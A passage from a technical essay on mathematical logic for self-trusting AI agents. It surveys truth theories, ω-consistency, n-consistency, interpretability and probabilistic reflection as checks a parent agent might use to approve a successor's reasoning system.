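His other main example changes only how a program lists the axioms. The "cautious enumeration" of ZFC lists the usual axioms one by one, but stops if the axioms listed so far prove that ZFC is inconsistent. Assuming that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, the listing never stops, so the cautious theory has exactly the axioms of ZFC. But ZFC cannot prove that the listing never stops, and the cautious theory is strictly weaker than ZFC in consistency strength.

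A doubly cautious version also stops if ZFC proves that there is a proof of its inconsistency, and it is weaker still. Continuing in this way gives a sequence that gets weaker forever, and other stopping rules give incomparable theories. Hamkins considers all of these natural, because mathematicians who found such a proof really would stop and reconsider. (Anyone who listed the axioms of U in this spirit would stop early, since U proves its own inconsistency in a few lines.)

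As with Feferman's description of PA, only the description of the axioms has changed. The cautious theories and ZFC have the same theorems despite their different strengths, so if one of them is sound, they all are. PA is sound and U is not, although they have the same strength. A theory's place in the ordering is therefore little evidence of whether it is true.

Meadows doubts Hamkins's counterexamples but thinks the deeper problem is the question itself. The claim that any two natural theories can be compared in consistency strength is too imprecise to prove or refute, because nobody has defined "natural" or even "large cardinal". Steel explains "natural" as meaning that set theorists considered the theory because it had "some set-theoretic idea" behind it. Meadows compares the claim to the Church–Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can compute everything that is computable in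 the informal sense. Both rest on the cases people have examined so far, but the record for natural theories is much less complete. For example, set theorists expect that adding a large cardinal called a supercompact cardinal gives the same strength as adding the proper forcing axiom, but they have not proved it.

Set theorists may also be unlikely to notice exceptions. To show that the consistency of T does not imply that of S, one needs a model in which T is consistent and S is not. If S is actually consistent, the "proof" of a contradiction in that model must have a nonstandard code number. But forcing and inner models, the main tools for building new models of set theory, do not change the natural numbers. Hamkins calls this confirmation bias. Meadows proves that no counterexample can come from transitive models, whose natural numbers are always standard.

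A program cannot check whether a theory is "natural", which is the practical difficulty for the designer of a successor. Even a human judge would have trouble with theories that have a clear idea behind them and are still false. Several such theories came from attempts to let an agent endorse its own conclusions, including a sequence that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built for tiling agents.

### The Friedman–Sheard theory of truth

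Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, but one can add a new predicate, True, and write axioms for it. *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) warns that these axioms must be chosen carefully. The obvious one, "True(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ, leads to a contradiction when φ is the liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not true.

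In 1987, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard investigated which principles of truth can be consistently combined. They considered twelve, which *Conceptual engineering for truth* (Scharp, 2020) describes as platitudes about truth that cannot all hold together. One of the consistent combinations is now called the Friedman–Sheard theory (FS). It adds the following principles to PA and allows induction on properties that mention truth.

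- An equation between numbers is true exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- "Not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true.
- "φ or ψ" is true exactly when φ is true or ψ is true.
- "For every n, φ(n)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n, and similarly for "for some n".
- From a proof of φ, one may infer True(φ), and from a proof of True(φ), one may infer φ.

The sentences φ and ψ may contain the word "True". The last principle is weaker than the obvious axiom because it applies only to sentences that FS has proved. FS proves neither the liar sentence nor its negation, so the principle never applies to them.

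FS is an attractive theory. *Development Processes* (2025) points out that its axioms follow Tarski's definition of truth, and that it proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true. An agent that reasons in FS can therefore endorse each of its theorems as it proves them. It cannot endorse them all in advance, because a proof in FS that every theorem of FS is true would also give a proof of Con(FS).

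### McGee's theorem

Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a broad family of theories of truth, which includes FS, is ω-inconsistent. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives the exact conditions. The theory must contain the weak arithmetic Q and allow the inference from a proof of φ to True(φ). It must also prove three things about truth:

- A sentence and its negation are never both true.
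- If "if φ, then ψ" and φ are both true, then ψ is true.
- If every instance of a general claim is true, then the general claim is true.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence γ. Let γ₀ be γ itself, let γ₁ be "γ₀ is true", let γ₂ be "γ₁ is true", and so on. The sentence γ is equivalent to "at least one of γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … is not true".

1. Suppose that γ is false. Then all of γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … are true.
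2. In particular γ₀, which is γ, is true. So the equivalent sentence, "some γₙ is not true", is true as well.
3. Since γ₁ is true, the sentence "γ₀ is true" is true. Since γ₂ is true, "γ₁ is true" is true, and so on. Every instance of the general claim "every γₙ is true" is therefore true, and so the general claim is true.
4. The sentences in steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so they cannot both be true. This proves γ.

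The theory has now proved that some γₙ is not true. But it has also proved γ, so it can prove True(γ), which means that γ₀ is true. From that it can prove True(True(γ)), which means that γ₁ is true, and so on. For each particular number n, the theory proves that γₙ is true.

The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent in the same way as U. Like U, it can still be consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the instances.

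Stern shows that this is Löb's theorem in a different form. A sentence φ is "ω-true" if φ, True(φ), True(True(φ)) and so on are all true. If one could infer a general claim from its infinitely many instances, "ω-true" would meet all the conditions that Löb's theorem places on "provable". Since the theory also proves that no contradiction is ω-true, it would then be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. FS avoids this only because proofs are finite and so cannot use infinitely many instances. *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) replaces truth with a notion about programs and finds that one version of the resulting theory is also ω-inconsistent.

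### Why the arithmetic of FS is still right

Unlike U, FS proves only true sentences about numbers. To see why, we can start with any set of sentences as a first guess at which sentences are true. We then evaluate every sentence over the ordinary natural numbers, reading "True" as "in the first guess", and the sentences that hold make up the second guess. Repeating this gives a third guess, a fourth, and so on.

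Every guess from the second onwards satisfies the axioms of FS for "not", "or", "for every" and "for some". If φ holds from some stage on, then True(φ) holds from the next stage on. A proof contains finitely many inferences from φ to True(φ), so its conclusion also holds from some stage on. If the conclusion does not mention truth, its truth value is the same at every stage, so it must be true. The opposite inference, from True(φ) to φ, yields no additional theorems about numbers.

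No single guess works for all of FS, because the number of stages needed has no upper limit. FS is ω-inconsistent, so it cannot hold of the ordinary numbers, whatever set of sentences "True" stands for. It is sound in the sense used here, which concerns only arithmetical sentences, but some of what it proves about truth must be wrong.

FS also proves more about numbers than PA does. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) reports that FS proves the same arithmetical sentences as ramified analysis up to level ω. That theory describes sets of numbers in stages, and each stage may refer only to earlier ones.

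A successor that reasons in FS would not wait for R, the program that searches for a contradiction in PA, because FS proves only true sentences about which programs halt. The false claim that some γₙ is not true can't mislead it in the same way, since no program can test whether an arbitrary sentence is true. The successor could go wrong when it generalises about truth, because it can prove that γₙ is true for any n that someone names but denies that every γₙ is true.

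### Is ω-inconsistency a defect?

Philosophers disagree about how much ω-inconsistency matters. *Development Processes* calls it the main philosophical drawback of FS. Cieśliński and colleagues go further and call it "almost as bad as full inconsistency", even in a theory whose mathematical theorems are all true.

The procedure of repeatedly revising a guess comes from Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory of truth. In this theory, the definition of "true" is circular and works as a rule for improving guesses. The liar sentence changes its value at every revision, while "2 + 2 = 4" settles at once. Some of the most attractive versions of the theory are ω-inconsistent, because each instance of a general claim settles eventually but later instances take longer, so there is no stage at which all of them have settled.

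Gupta accepts this result, arguing that any logic of circular definitions must tolerate ω-inconsistency because otherwise it would have no workable proof system and "true" could not express generalisations as it usually does. A more recent version of the theory challenges both arguments. It fixes a number N in advance and counts a sentence as true if it holds after N revisions of every guess that keeps recurring. In a typical case, this settles roughly the first N instances and leaves the rest open, so there is no ω-inconsistency. For any finite collection of sentences, a large enough N gives the same verdicts as the ω-inconsistent version.

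The disagreement is partly about what the theory is for. Someone who uses a truth predicate to prove theorems about numbers loses nothing by using FS. But an agent deciding whether to trust a successor needs a general claim about conclusions it has not seen, and FS can get general claims wrong.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Another way to seek self-trust is to replace proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

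Let Pr(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to the sentence φ. The assignment is coherent if logically valid sentences get probability 1 and if

Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ)

whenever φ and ψ contradict each other. Coherence is the counterpart of consistency, because a set of axioms is consistent exactly when some coherent assignment gives every axiom probability 1.

For this reason, coherence does not rule out the same false theories. U can be extended to a complete consistent theory, and it is coherent to give probability 1 to every sentence that this theory proves and 0 to every sentence that it refutes. This assignment gives probability 1 to "n does not code a contradiction in PA" for each number n, but probability 0 to the claim that no number codes one.

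A stronger requirement, countable additivity, rules this out. It says that the probability of "some number has property A" is the limit of the probabilities of

"0 has A", "0 or 1 has A", "0, 1 or 2 has A", …

In the example, each of these probabilities is 0, so the probability that some number codes a contradiction would also have to be 0. But if an agent is certain of basic arithmetic and its probabilities are countably additive in this sense, it must give probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence, and no program can compute such an assignment.

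A further problem arises if the agent can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues compare two theories of such assignments. Both include a rule, like the one in FS, that lets us infer Pr(φ) = 1 from a proof of φ. The first theory requires additivity only for finitely many sentences, and all its theorems are true on a suitable interpretation over the ordinary numbers. The second adds countable additivity, which keeps the agent's beliefs in general claims about numbers in line with its beliefs in their instances. An argument adapted from McGee's shows that this addition makes the theory ω-inconsistent, as FS is, although its purely mathematical theorems are still true. Cieśliński and colleagues accept the first theory and reject the second.

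Cieśliński and colleagues show that a consistent extension of even the first theory cannot prove that all its own theorems have probability 1. Since the extension gives 0 = 1 probability 0, such a proof would again establish the extension's own consistency.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

An agent might at least trust its own probabilities, in a natural sense: if it learned that its probability for φ was a, it would give φ probability a. Cieśliński and colleagues use a sentence λ, equivalent to "Pr(λ) is less than 1", to show that this principle contradicts their first theory.

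1. Suppose the agent gave some positive probability to the claim that Pr(λ) = 1. On learning that claim, it would have to give λ probability 1. But the claim implies that λ is false.
2. The claim therefore has probability 0. Since the claim is equivalent to the negation of λ, it follows that Pr(λ) = 1.
3. The theory has now proved that Pr(λ) = 1, so it may infer that this claim has probability 1, which contradicts step 2.

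In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a principle that avoids this contradiction by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly inexact. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

The inner Pr is the agent's symbol for its own probabilities. The agent can know its probability for φ to any desired precision, but need not know the exact value. There is a proof that some coherent assignments satisfy this principle.

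The sentence λ, which says that the agent's probability for λ is less than 1, no longer causes a contradiction. If Pr(λ) were less than 1, the reflection principle would make the agent certain of that, and therefore certain of λ, so Pr(λ) would be 1. Hence Pr(λ) = 1, and the agent is certain that its probability for λ is less than 1. But by the reflection principle, it is also certain that this probability is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99, and so on for every bound below 1. No real number below 1 exceeds all of these bounds. The agent's beliefs about itself are coherent, but they could be true only if its probabilities included nonstandard numbers.

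This gap between general claims and their instances makes procrastination possible. Benja Fallenstein showed that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox, in what Fallenstein and Soares describe as almost the same form as in proof-based systems. In a simple version, there is one agent at each step, and all the agents assign the same probabilities. Each agent presses the button exactly when it assigns a probability below 0.99 to a later press. Let Bₙ be the sentence "someone presses the button at step n or later".

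1. Suppose Pr(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain of this, and so it is certain that the agent at step n will press. Then Pr(Bₙ) = 1.
2. Otherwise, Pr(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, Pr(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 too.
3. So Pr(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, whichever case holds.
4. The agent at each step therefore gives a later press a probability of at least 0.99, and does not press.

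Nobody ever presses the button, although at every step the agent is at least 99 percent sure that somebody will. The reflective-oracle version of the paradox required the probability of a later press to be exactly 1, but here 0.99 is enough. These agents fail because they trust their own probabilities. Unlike the successor that reasons in U, they don't need a false axiom about numbers to go wrong.

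### Trust between expected-utility agents

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself, an approach that avoids proofs. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. They describe their three theorems as mathematical sketches.

The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation at once, as a single policy. If utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, and not on whether it modified itself to get there, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because all the decisions come from a single calculation, so there is no later decision-maker for the agent to trust.

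Demski and colleagues' second theorem is about an agent that chooses each response separately. It needs the extra assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own. They concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain.

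The third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others.

- Each self-modification changes one response and cannot set off further modifications.
- A modification has the same expected utility as behaving that way without it.
- The agent expects its best response to one observation to remain best when it takes its other responses into account.
- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not which actions the rule will select.
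- The agent expects an action chosen by maximisation to be at least as good as the best action it can now identify.

This theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent need not predict what it will do later. But Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also relies on the agent having expectations about its own expectations. They suggest that the framework of Christiano and his co-authors could make this rigorous, although nobody could compute with it.

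All the expectations in these theorems come from the agent's own prior, which need not be accurate. The first theorem applies even to an agent that is certain of the axioms of U. If that agent's policy is to let R press the button, it expects the policy to succeed and sees no advantage in rewriting itself, so it may wait for R forever.

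## Stronger checks and the false theories that pass them

A designer who wants to exclude U can replace the consistency check with a stricter one. The options range from requiring that the successor's theory agree with the parent's to requiring a proof in set theory that the successor's axioms are true. To compare them, we need a finer classification of sentences than Σ1 and Π1.

A Σ2 sentence claims that some number m makes a Π1 claim true. "From some step on, the alarm stays silent" is an example, because it means there is a step m after which the alarm never sounds. A Π2 sentence claims that for every m, some number passes a test, as in "every request eventually gets an answer". Each further alternation of "some" and "every" raises the level by one. With infinitely many servers, "some server eventually answers each of its requests" is Σ3 (for some server, for every request, at some step).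 The negation of a Σn sentence is a Πn sentence, and a sentence of one level also belongs to every higher level.

### Consistency with the parent's theory

In the button example, the parent reasoned in PA + Con(PA), and U's extra axiom contradicted Con(PA). A parent that reasons in T could require T and T′ to be consistent when combined. With this check, the parent in the example would derive a contradiction in a line or two and reject U.

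The demand does not exclude T + ¬Con(T). This theory already contains T, so combining the two adds nothing. It is consistent if T is, by the same argument that showed U to be consistent. If T is PA + Con(PA), the new theory proves, as T does, that PA is consistent, but it also proves that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. A successor using this theory could connect the button to a program that searches for a contradiction in PA + Con(PA), and would wait forever for it to find one.

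The parent also cannot confirm that any theory passes, because a proof in T that the combination is consistent would give a proof of Con(T), and a consistent T cannot prove Con(T). The parent can therefore use this check only to reject a successor, by finding a contradiction.

### Interpretability and new Π1 theorems

PA proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, although it cannot prove this for all of them together. So a parent could ask for less than a proof of Con(T′), namely a separate consistency proof for each finite part of T′. Suppose that T contains PA, that T′ contains T, and that both are theories in the language of arithmetic. Hájek (1987), in *Partial conservativity revisited*, lists three conditions that are each equivalent to this one:

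- T interprets T′. In other words, there is a translation of the language of T′ under which T proves every axiom of T′.
- T′ proves no Π1 sentence that T does not already prove.
- Some description of the axioms of T′, which T can confirm for each particular sentence, lets T prove that T′ is consistent.

Interpretability is weaker evidence for a theory than it looks. It lets the parent read the successor's axioms as true statements about objects the parent already accepts, but the last condition on the list allows contrived descriptions of the kind Feferman gave for PA.

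PA interprets U using the model that Feferman defined within PA. Per Lindström's much shorter proof takes place inside PA. Feferman recalls that Lindström asked him in 1996 whether he had known of this proof. He had not, and he thought that if he had, he might never have come up with the contrived descriptions.

1. Either PA is consistent or it is not.
2. If PA is consistent, then so is U, and a version of the completeness theorem that PA can prove supplies a definition of a model of U.
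3. If PA is inconsistent, then ¬Con(PA) is true, so the numbers themselves satisfy the axioms of U.
4. Define a structure as the model from step 2 if PA is consistent, and as the numbers themselves otherwise. The axioms of U hold in this structure in both cases.

PA does not have to settle which case holds, so this gives a single interpretation of U in PA.

Hájek also notes that PA does not interpret PA + Con(PA). The reason is that PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA), a Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. So a parent that reasons in PA and uses this check would accept the false theory and reject the true one. A consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, so the only consistent extensions of PA that fail the check are those that prove a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. The check does exclude some false theories, such as Rosser's PA + ¬ρ, but only because their false axiom has a true Π1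 consequence that PA cannot prove.

The check can also accept an axiom in one theory and its negation in another. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) describes Orey sentences, which are sentences φ for which neither PA + φ nor PA + ¬φ proves a Π1 sentence that PA doesn't already prove. PA interprets both theories, even though one of them has a false axiom.

As first defined, interpretability is a Σ3 condition, since it requires that there be a translation under which every axiom has a proof. *Interpretability in PRA* (2020) points out that the version with finite parts is Π2, since it requires only that there be a proof for every finite part. Solovay proved in *On Interpretability in Peano Arithmetic*, an unpublished 1976 letter to Hájek, that the set of sentences φ for which PA interprets PA + φ is Π2-complete, so every other Π2 question reduces to this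 one. No program can therefore list all the sentences that pass, or all those that fail.

These equivalences depend on T having infinitely many axioms of the right kind. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (Joosten, 2016) studies which conditions they need. Hájek's main example of how they fail is ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that has finitely many axioms but proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. For a parent theory like this, a program can list the sentences that pass the interpretability check. But some Π1 sentence and its negation both pass the check, which can't happen with PA.

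### ω-consistency

Requiring ω-consistency, as Gödel did in 1931, excludes U. An ω-consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove a false Σ2 sentence.

1. Suppose T proves a false Σ2 sentence, "for some m, A(m)", where A(m) is a Π1 claim about m.
2. Since the sentence is false, A(m) is false for each number m.
3. The negation of A(m) is then a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it.
4. T therefore proves that some number has the property A, and also proves, for each number, that it lacks A. So T is ω-inconsistent.

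Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, shows that the protection extends to Π3 sentences. If T proves a Π3 sentence, "for every k, B(k)", then it proves each instance B(k). Each instance is a Σ2 sentence, so it is true by the Σ2 result, and the general claim is therefore true as well. An ω-consistent successor can thus be trusted when it proves that a task will eventually be done, that every request will get an answer, or that an alarm will eventually stop for good.

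An ω-consistent theory can prove a false Σ3 sentence. Gödel described ω-consistency as "much weaker" than soundness but, as Salehi points out, never showed why. The first published proof that Salehi knows of appeared in a 1955 review by Georg Kreisel. Isaacson's *A question about ω-consistent theories* (2009) gives the argument in a few lines. Let K be a self-referential sentence that means "adding this sentence to PA gives an ω-inconsistent theory".

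1. Suppose K is true. Then PA + K has only true axioms, so it is sound and therefore ω-consistent.
2. But K says that PA + K is ω-inconsistent, so K would be false. This contradicts the supposition.
3. So K is false, which means that PA + K is ω-consistent.

K says that, for some property, there is a proof that some number lacks it and, for each number, a proof that the number has it. This makes K a Σ3 sentence. Salehi shows that K is provably equivalent to ¬ω-Con(PA), the claim that PA itself is ω-inconsistent. So Kreisel's theory is PA + ¬ω-Con(PA), which is U with ω-consistency in place of consistency.

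A successor that reasons in PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) could be misled about an endless row of servers. The row has one server for each property A for which PA proves "some number lacks A". When a server receives the number n as a request, it searches for a proof in PA that n has A, and answers if it finds one. If a server answered every request, PA would be ω-inconsistent. The successor's theory proves that such a server exists, but in fact every server leaves some request unanswered.

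Salehi also proves that for any ω-consistent theory T whose axioms a program can list, there is a true Π3 sentence ρ such that T + ρ and T + ¬ρ are both ω-consistent. A search that checks for ω-consistency can therefore still add the false axiom ¬ρ. If a search adds axioms forever and the theory is consistent at every stage, the union of all the stages is also consistent. This can fail for ω-consistency. Salehi gives a sequence of ω-consistent theories, each extending the one before, whose union is ω-inconsistent.

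### n-consistency

A theory is n-consistent if adding a true Πn sentence to it never creates a contradiction. Łełyk and Walsh state that this is equivalent to two forms of partial soundness: every Σn sentence the theory proves is true, and every Πn+1 sentence it proves is true.

The first equivalence holds because a theory contradicts a true Πn sentence exactly when it proves the sentence's negation, which is a false Σn sentence. For the second, suppose every Σn theorem of the theory is true and the theory proves a Πn+1 sentence, "for every k, B(k)", where each B(k) is a Σn sentence. The theory then proves each B(k), so each B(k) is true, and therefore the Πn+1 sentence is true. The converse holds because every Σn sentence also counts as Πn+1.

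When n = 0, the added sentences are the true ones that a finite calculation can settle. A theory with basic arithmetic already proves them, so 0-consistency is the same as ordinary consistency, and the equivalence becomes the earlier result about Π1 theorems.

The Πn+1 sentence nCon(T) expresses n-consistency, meaning that T + φ is consistent for every true Πn sentence φ. A parent that proves nCon(T′) can conclude that any Πn+1 sentence is true if T′ proves it, so a designer can choose n to suit the successor's goals. 1-consistency is enough for the goals "the task is eventually done" and "every request eventually gets an answer". U is not 1-consistent, because it proves the false Σ1 sentence that R halts.

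The higher levels require a stronger parent. If PA is 1-consistent, then it is consistent, so Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence and PA + Con(PA) is consistent too. PA can carry out this reasoning, so if PA + Con(PA) proved 1Con(PA), it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory of this kind. The parent in the button example therefore cannot use this check to approve a successor that reasons in PA. Repeating the argument shows that 1Con(PA) is stronger than any finite number of steps that each add the consistency of the theory so far. Whether there can be an infinite sequence of theories, each proving the next one n-consistent, depends on n.

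The construction of U works for n-consistency at every n. If T contains PA and is n-consistent, then T + ¬nCon(T) is also n-consistent, even though its added axiom is a false Σn+1 sentence.

1. Suppose that T + ¬nCon(T) is not n-consistent. Then some true Πn sentence π contradicts it.
2. T + π therefore proves nCon(T).
3. T + π also proves that π is a true Πn sentence. By the definition of nCon(T), it follows that T + π is consistent.
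4. So T + π proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + π is inconsistent.
5. But T is n-consistent and π is a true Πn sentence, so T + π is consistent. This is a contradiction.

When T = PA and n = 0, the theory is U. For PA, Kogure and Kurahashi use the stronger fact that if n is at least 1, PA + ¬nCon(PA) proves no Πₙ₊₁ sentence that PA does not prove. Similarly, U proves no Π₁ sentence that PA does not prove.

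For n = 1, the false axiom is the statement that PA is not 1-consistent, meaning that some program runs forever although PA proves that it halts. Suppose a machine lists the programs that PA proves to halt, runs them one after another, and sounds an alarm each time one finishes. PA + ¬1Con(PA) proves that the machine gets stuck on some program and the alarm stays silent from then on. In fact PA is sound, so every program halts and the alarm keeps sounding forever. A successor whose goal was for the alarm to fall permanently silent could choose this machine. A successor whose goal was for the alarm to sound at least once would not be misled in this way, because the theory proves no false Σ1 sentence.

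All these theories are ω-inconsistent. The axiom ¬nCon(PA) means that there is a pair consisting of a true Πn sentence and a proof in PA of its negation, but PA can rule out any particular pair. If the supposed proof is not valid, a finite calculation shows this. If it is valid, PA proves the negation of the sentence, and therefore that the sentence is not true.

An ω-consistency check excludes PA + ¬nCon(PA) for every n. But it accepts Kreisel's theory, which proves a false Σ3 sentence and so fails a 3-consistency check. ω-consistency implies 2-consistency but not 3-consistency, and n-consistency doesn't imply ω-consistency for any n.

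Kreisel used "n-consistent" for ω-consistency restricted to properties of limited complexity. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) reports that, for n up to 2, this is equivalent to the truth of all the theory's Σn theorems. From n = 3 on, a theory can be n-consistent in Kreisel's sense and still prove a false Σn sentence.

### No new theorems about the goals

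A designer who trusts the parent's theorems about its goals could require that the successor prove no new theorems about them. If the goals are Π2 sentences, for example, T′ must prove no Π2 sentence that T does not. Logicians call such a T′ conservative over T for Π2 sentences. If all of T's Π2 theorems are true, then all of the successor's Π2 theorems are true too.

Whether the check excludes useful successors depends on the form of the goals. For Σ1 goals it excludes none, because PA already proves every true Σ1 sentence. If PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, the check accepts exactly the extensions of PA whose Σ1 theorems are all true, so it rejects U. For Π2 goals, the check excludes some useful successors, such as one that proves that the machine in the Paris–Harrington example answers every request, which PA cannot prove.

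A parent cannot rely on this check alone when it licenses a successor. If it proves in T that T′ yields no new theorems about its goals, it can infer "T proves that the action is safe" from "T′ proves that the action is safe". To conclude that the action is safe, it still needs an instance of the soundness schema for T, and by Löb's theorem T proves that instance only if T already proves that the action is safe. An outside designer who trusts T does not have this problem.

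The check also leaves the parent's own errors in place. A parent that reasons in U would accept a successor that reasons in U, since the successor proves nothing new. If a consistent theory T already proves a false Σ1 sentence, even a true axiom can add errors. Hájek reports that adding Con(T) to T yields no new Σ1 theorems exactly when T proves no false Σ1 sentence. Adding the true axiom Con(T) to such a T therefore yields new Σ1 theorems, all of them false because T already proved every true Σ1 sentence.

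Conservativity is a Π2 condition because it requires that for every proof of a goal sentence in T′, there is a proof of the same sentence in T. According to Hájek's survey, it is Π2-complete for Σn and for Πn sentences at every level. Its complexity, unlike that of n-consistency, does not increase with the complexity of the goals, because conservativity is defined by comparing proofs in the two theories, without reference to truth.

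### A proof of truth in a stronger theory

A theory such as ZFC can define the standard model of arithmetic (the ordinary natural numbers) and what it means for an arithmetical sentence to hold in it. It can therefore express directly, in one sentence, that every axiom of a successor T′ is true. If it proves that sentence, it can also prove that every theorem of T′ is true. ZFC proves that every axiom of PA is true. It also proves that U has a false axiom, because it proves Con(PA).

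This doesn't require set theory. Heck recalls in *The Strength of Truth-Theories* that Tarski showed how to add a theory of truth to many theories, and that the result is consistent if the original theory is. If we add a truth predicate with Tarski's axioms to PA and allow induction on formulas that contain this predicate, the enlarged theory proves that every theorem of PA is true.

The result is only as reliable as the theory that proves it. For example, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that the axioms of PA + ¬Con(ZFC) hold in the standard model. In any model of this set theory, the structure that satisfies the definition of the standard model contains a nonstandard number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. An examiner who relied on this theory would therefore approve a false successor.

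However, the examiner does not have to trust all of ZFC. If ZFC proves that the axioms of T′ are true, then every arithmetical theorem of T′ is also a theorem of ZFC. If the successor's goals are Π1 sentences, it is enough that ZFC is consistent, and if they are Πn+1 sentences, it is enough that ZFC is n-consistent.

This also means the successor can never prove an arithmetical sentence that ZFC cannot. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that the axioms of PA + Con(ZFC) are true, so this theory fails the check even though its axioms are true. Whether ZFC proves that a theory's axioms are true is a Σ1 condition, so a search through ZFC's proofs will eventually confirm any theory that passes.

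### Why soundness is not an arithmetical condition

No arithmetical formula holds of exactly the sound theories. Since PA is sound, PA + φ is sound exactly when φ is true, so such a formula would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

For each fixed n, arithmetic can define truth for Σn and Πn sentences. For example, a Π1 sentence is true if no number fails its test. Each extra level needs another "some" or "every" in the definition, so no single formula covers all levels. This is why the formula nCon(T) exists for each n, while soundness requires T to be n-consistent for all n at once.

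A single sentence also cannot give the whole soundness schema for one fixed theory. Suppose that σ is consistent with PA and that PA + σ proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Take φ to be ¬σ. Since PA + σ refutes ¬σ, it proves that PA does not prove ¬σ, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA + σ. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + σ is then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that σ is consistent with PA.

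Kreisel's proof, which Salehi compares to the proof of Tarski's theorem, also applies to other checks. It uses only two facts about ω-consistency, that arithmetic can express it and that every sound theory in the language of arithmetic has it. For any other check with these two properties, let κ be a sentence that means "PA + κ fails the check". Then, as with K, κ is false and PA + κ passes. PA + κ is U when the check is consistency, and PA + ¬nCon(PA) when it is n-consistency.

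So every check that arithmetic can express either accepts some false theory or rejects some true one. The table shows the results of applying the checks to theories that extend PA in the language of arithmetic. The parent reasons in PA, and the arithmetical theorems of ZFC are assumed to be true.

| Check | Does U pass? | A false theory that passes | A true theory that fails | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
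| Consistent with PA | Yes | U | None | Π1 |
| Interpretable in PA (no new Π1 theorems) | Yes | U | PA + Con(PA) | Π2 |
| ω-consistent | No | PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) | None | Π3 |
| n-consistent, for a fixed n of at least 1 | No | PA + ¬nCon(PA) | None | Πn+1 |
| No new Σ1 theorems | No | PA + ¬1Con(PA) | None | Π2 |
| No new Π2 theorems | No | PA + ¬1Con(PA) | PA + Con(PA) | Π2 |
| ZFC proves that the axioms are true | No | None | PA + Con(ZFC) | Σ1 |
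| Sound | No | None | None | Not expressible in arithmetic |

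## Endless lines of successors

The checks in the last section concern one parent and one successor. If every successor is to build another, without end, the agents need an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and each theory proves something about the next. (The tower in the first section was numbered the other way, and its line of successors ended at T₀.)

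The sequence cannot return to an earlier theory. Suppose T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent. Con(T₀) is a Π1 sentence, and T₀ can prove that the Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true. So T₀ proves Con(T₀), and T₀ is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Łełyk and Walsh note that the same holds for longer loops. An endless line must therefore contain infinitely many different theories, and whether they can all be true depends on what each must prove about the next.

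### A circular definition

The most demanding choice is the full soundness schema. One could try to define all the theories at once by letting each Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Each theory is then defined in terms of the next, without end, so it isn't obvious that this defines anything. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that definitions of this kind define exactly one sequence of theories.

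Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sequence that fits the definition. The proof that there is only one uses Löb's theorem. Suppose V₀, V₁, … and W₀, W₁, … both fit the definition.

1. Suppose PA proves that Vₙ and Wₙ have the same theorems for every n.
2. Each Vₙ contains PA, so it proves this too.
3. The extra axioms of Vₙ mention provability in Vₙ₊₁, and those of Wₙ mention provability in Wₙ₊₁. By step 2, Vₙ proves that the two notions coincide, so it proves all the axioms of Wₙ. In the same way, Wₙ proves all the axioms of Vₙ.
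4. So Vₙ and Wₙ do have the same theorems for every n. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the claim without the supposition in step 1.

A sequence of inconsistent theories fits the definition. If Tₙ₊₁ proves every sentence, then PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ does too. Since only one sequence fits, every theory in it is inconsistent.

### The Yudkowsky–Herreshoff sequence

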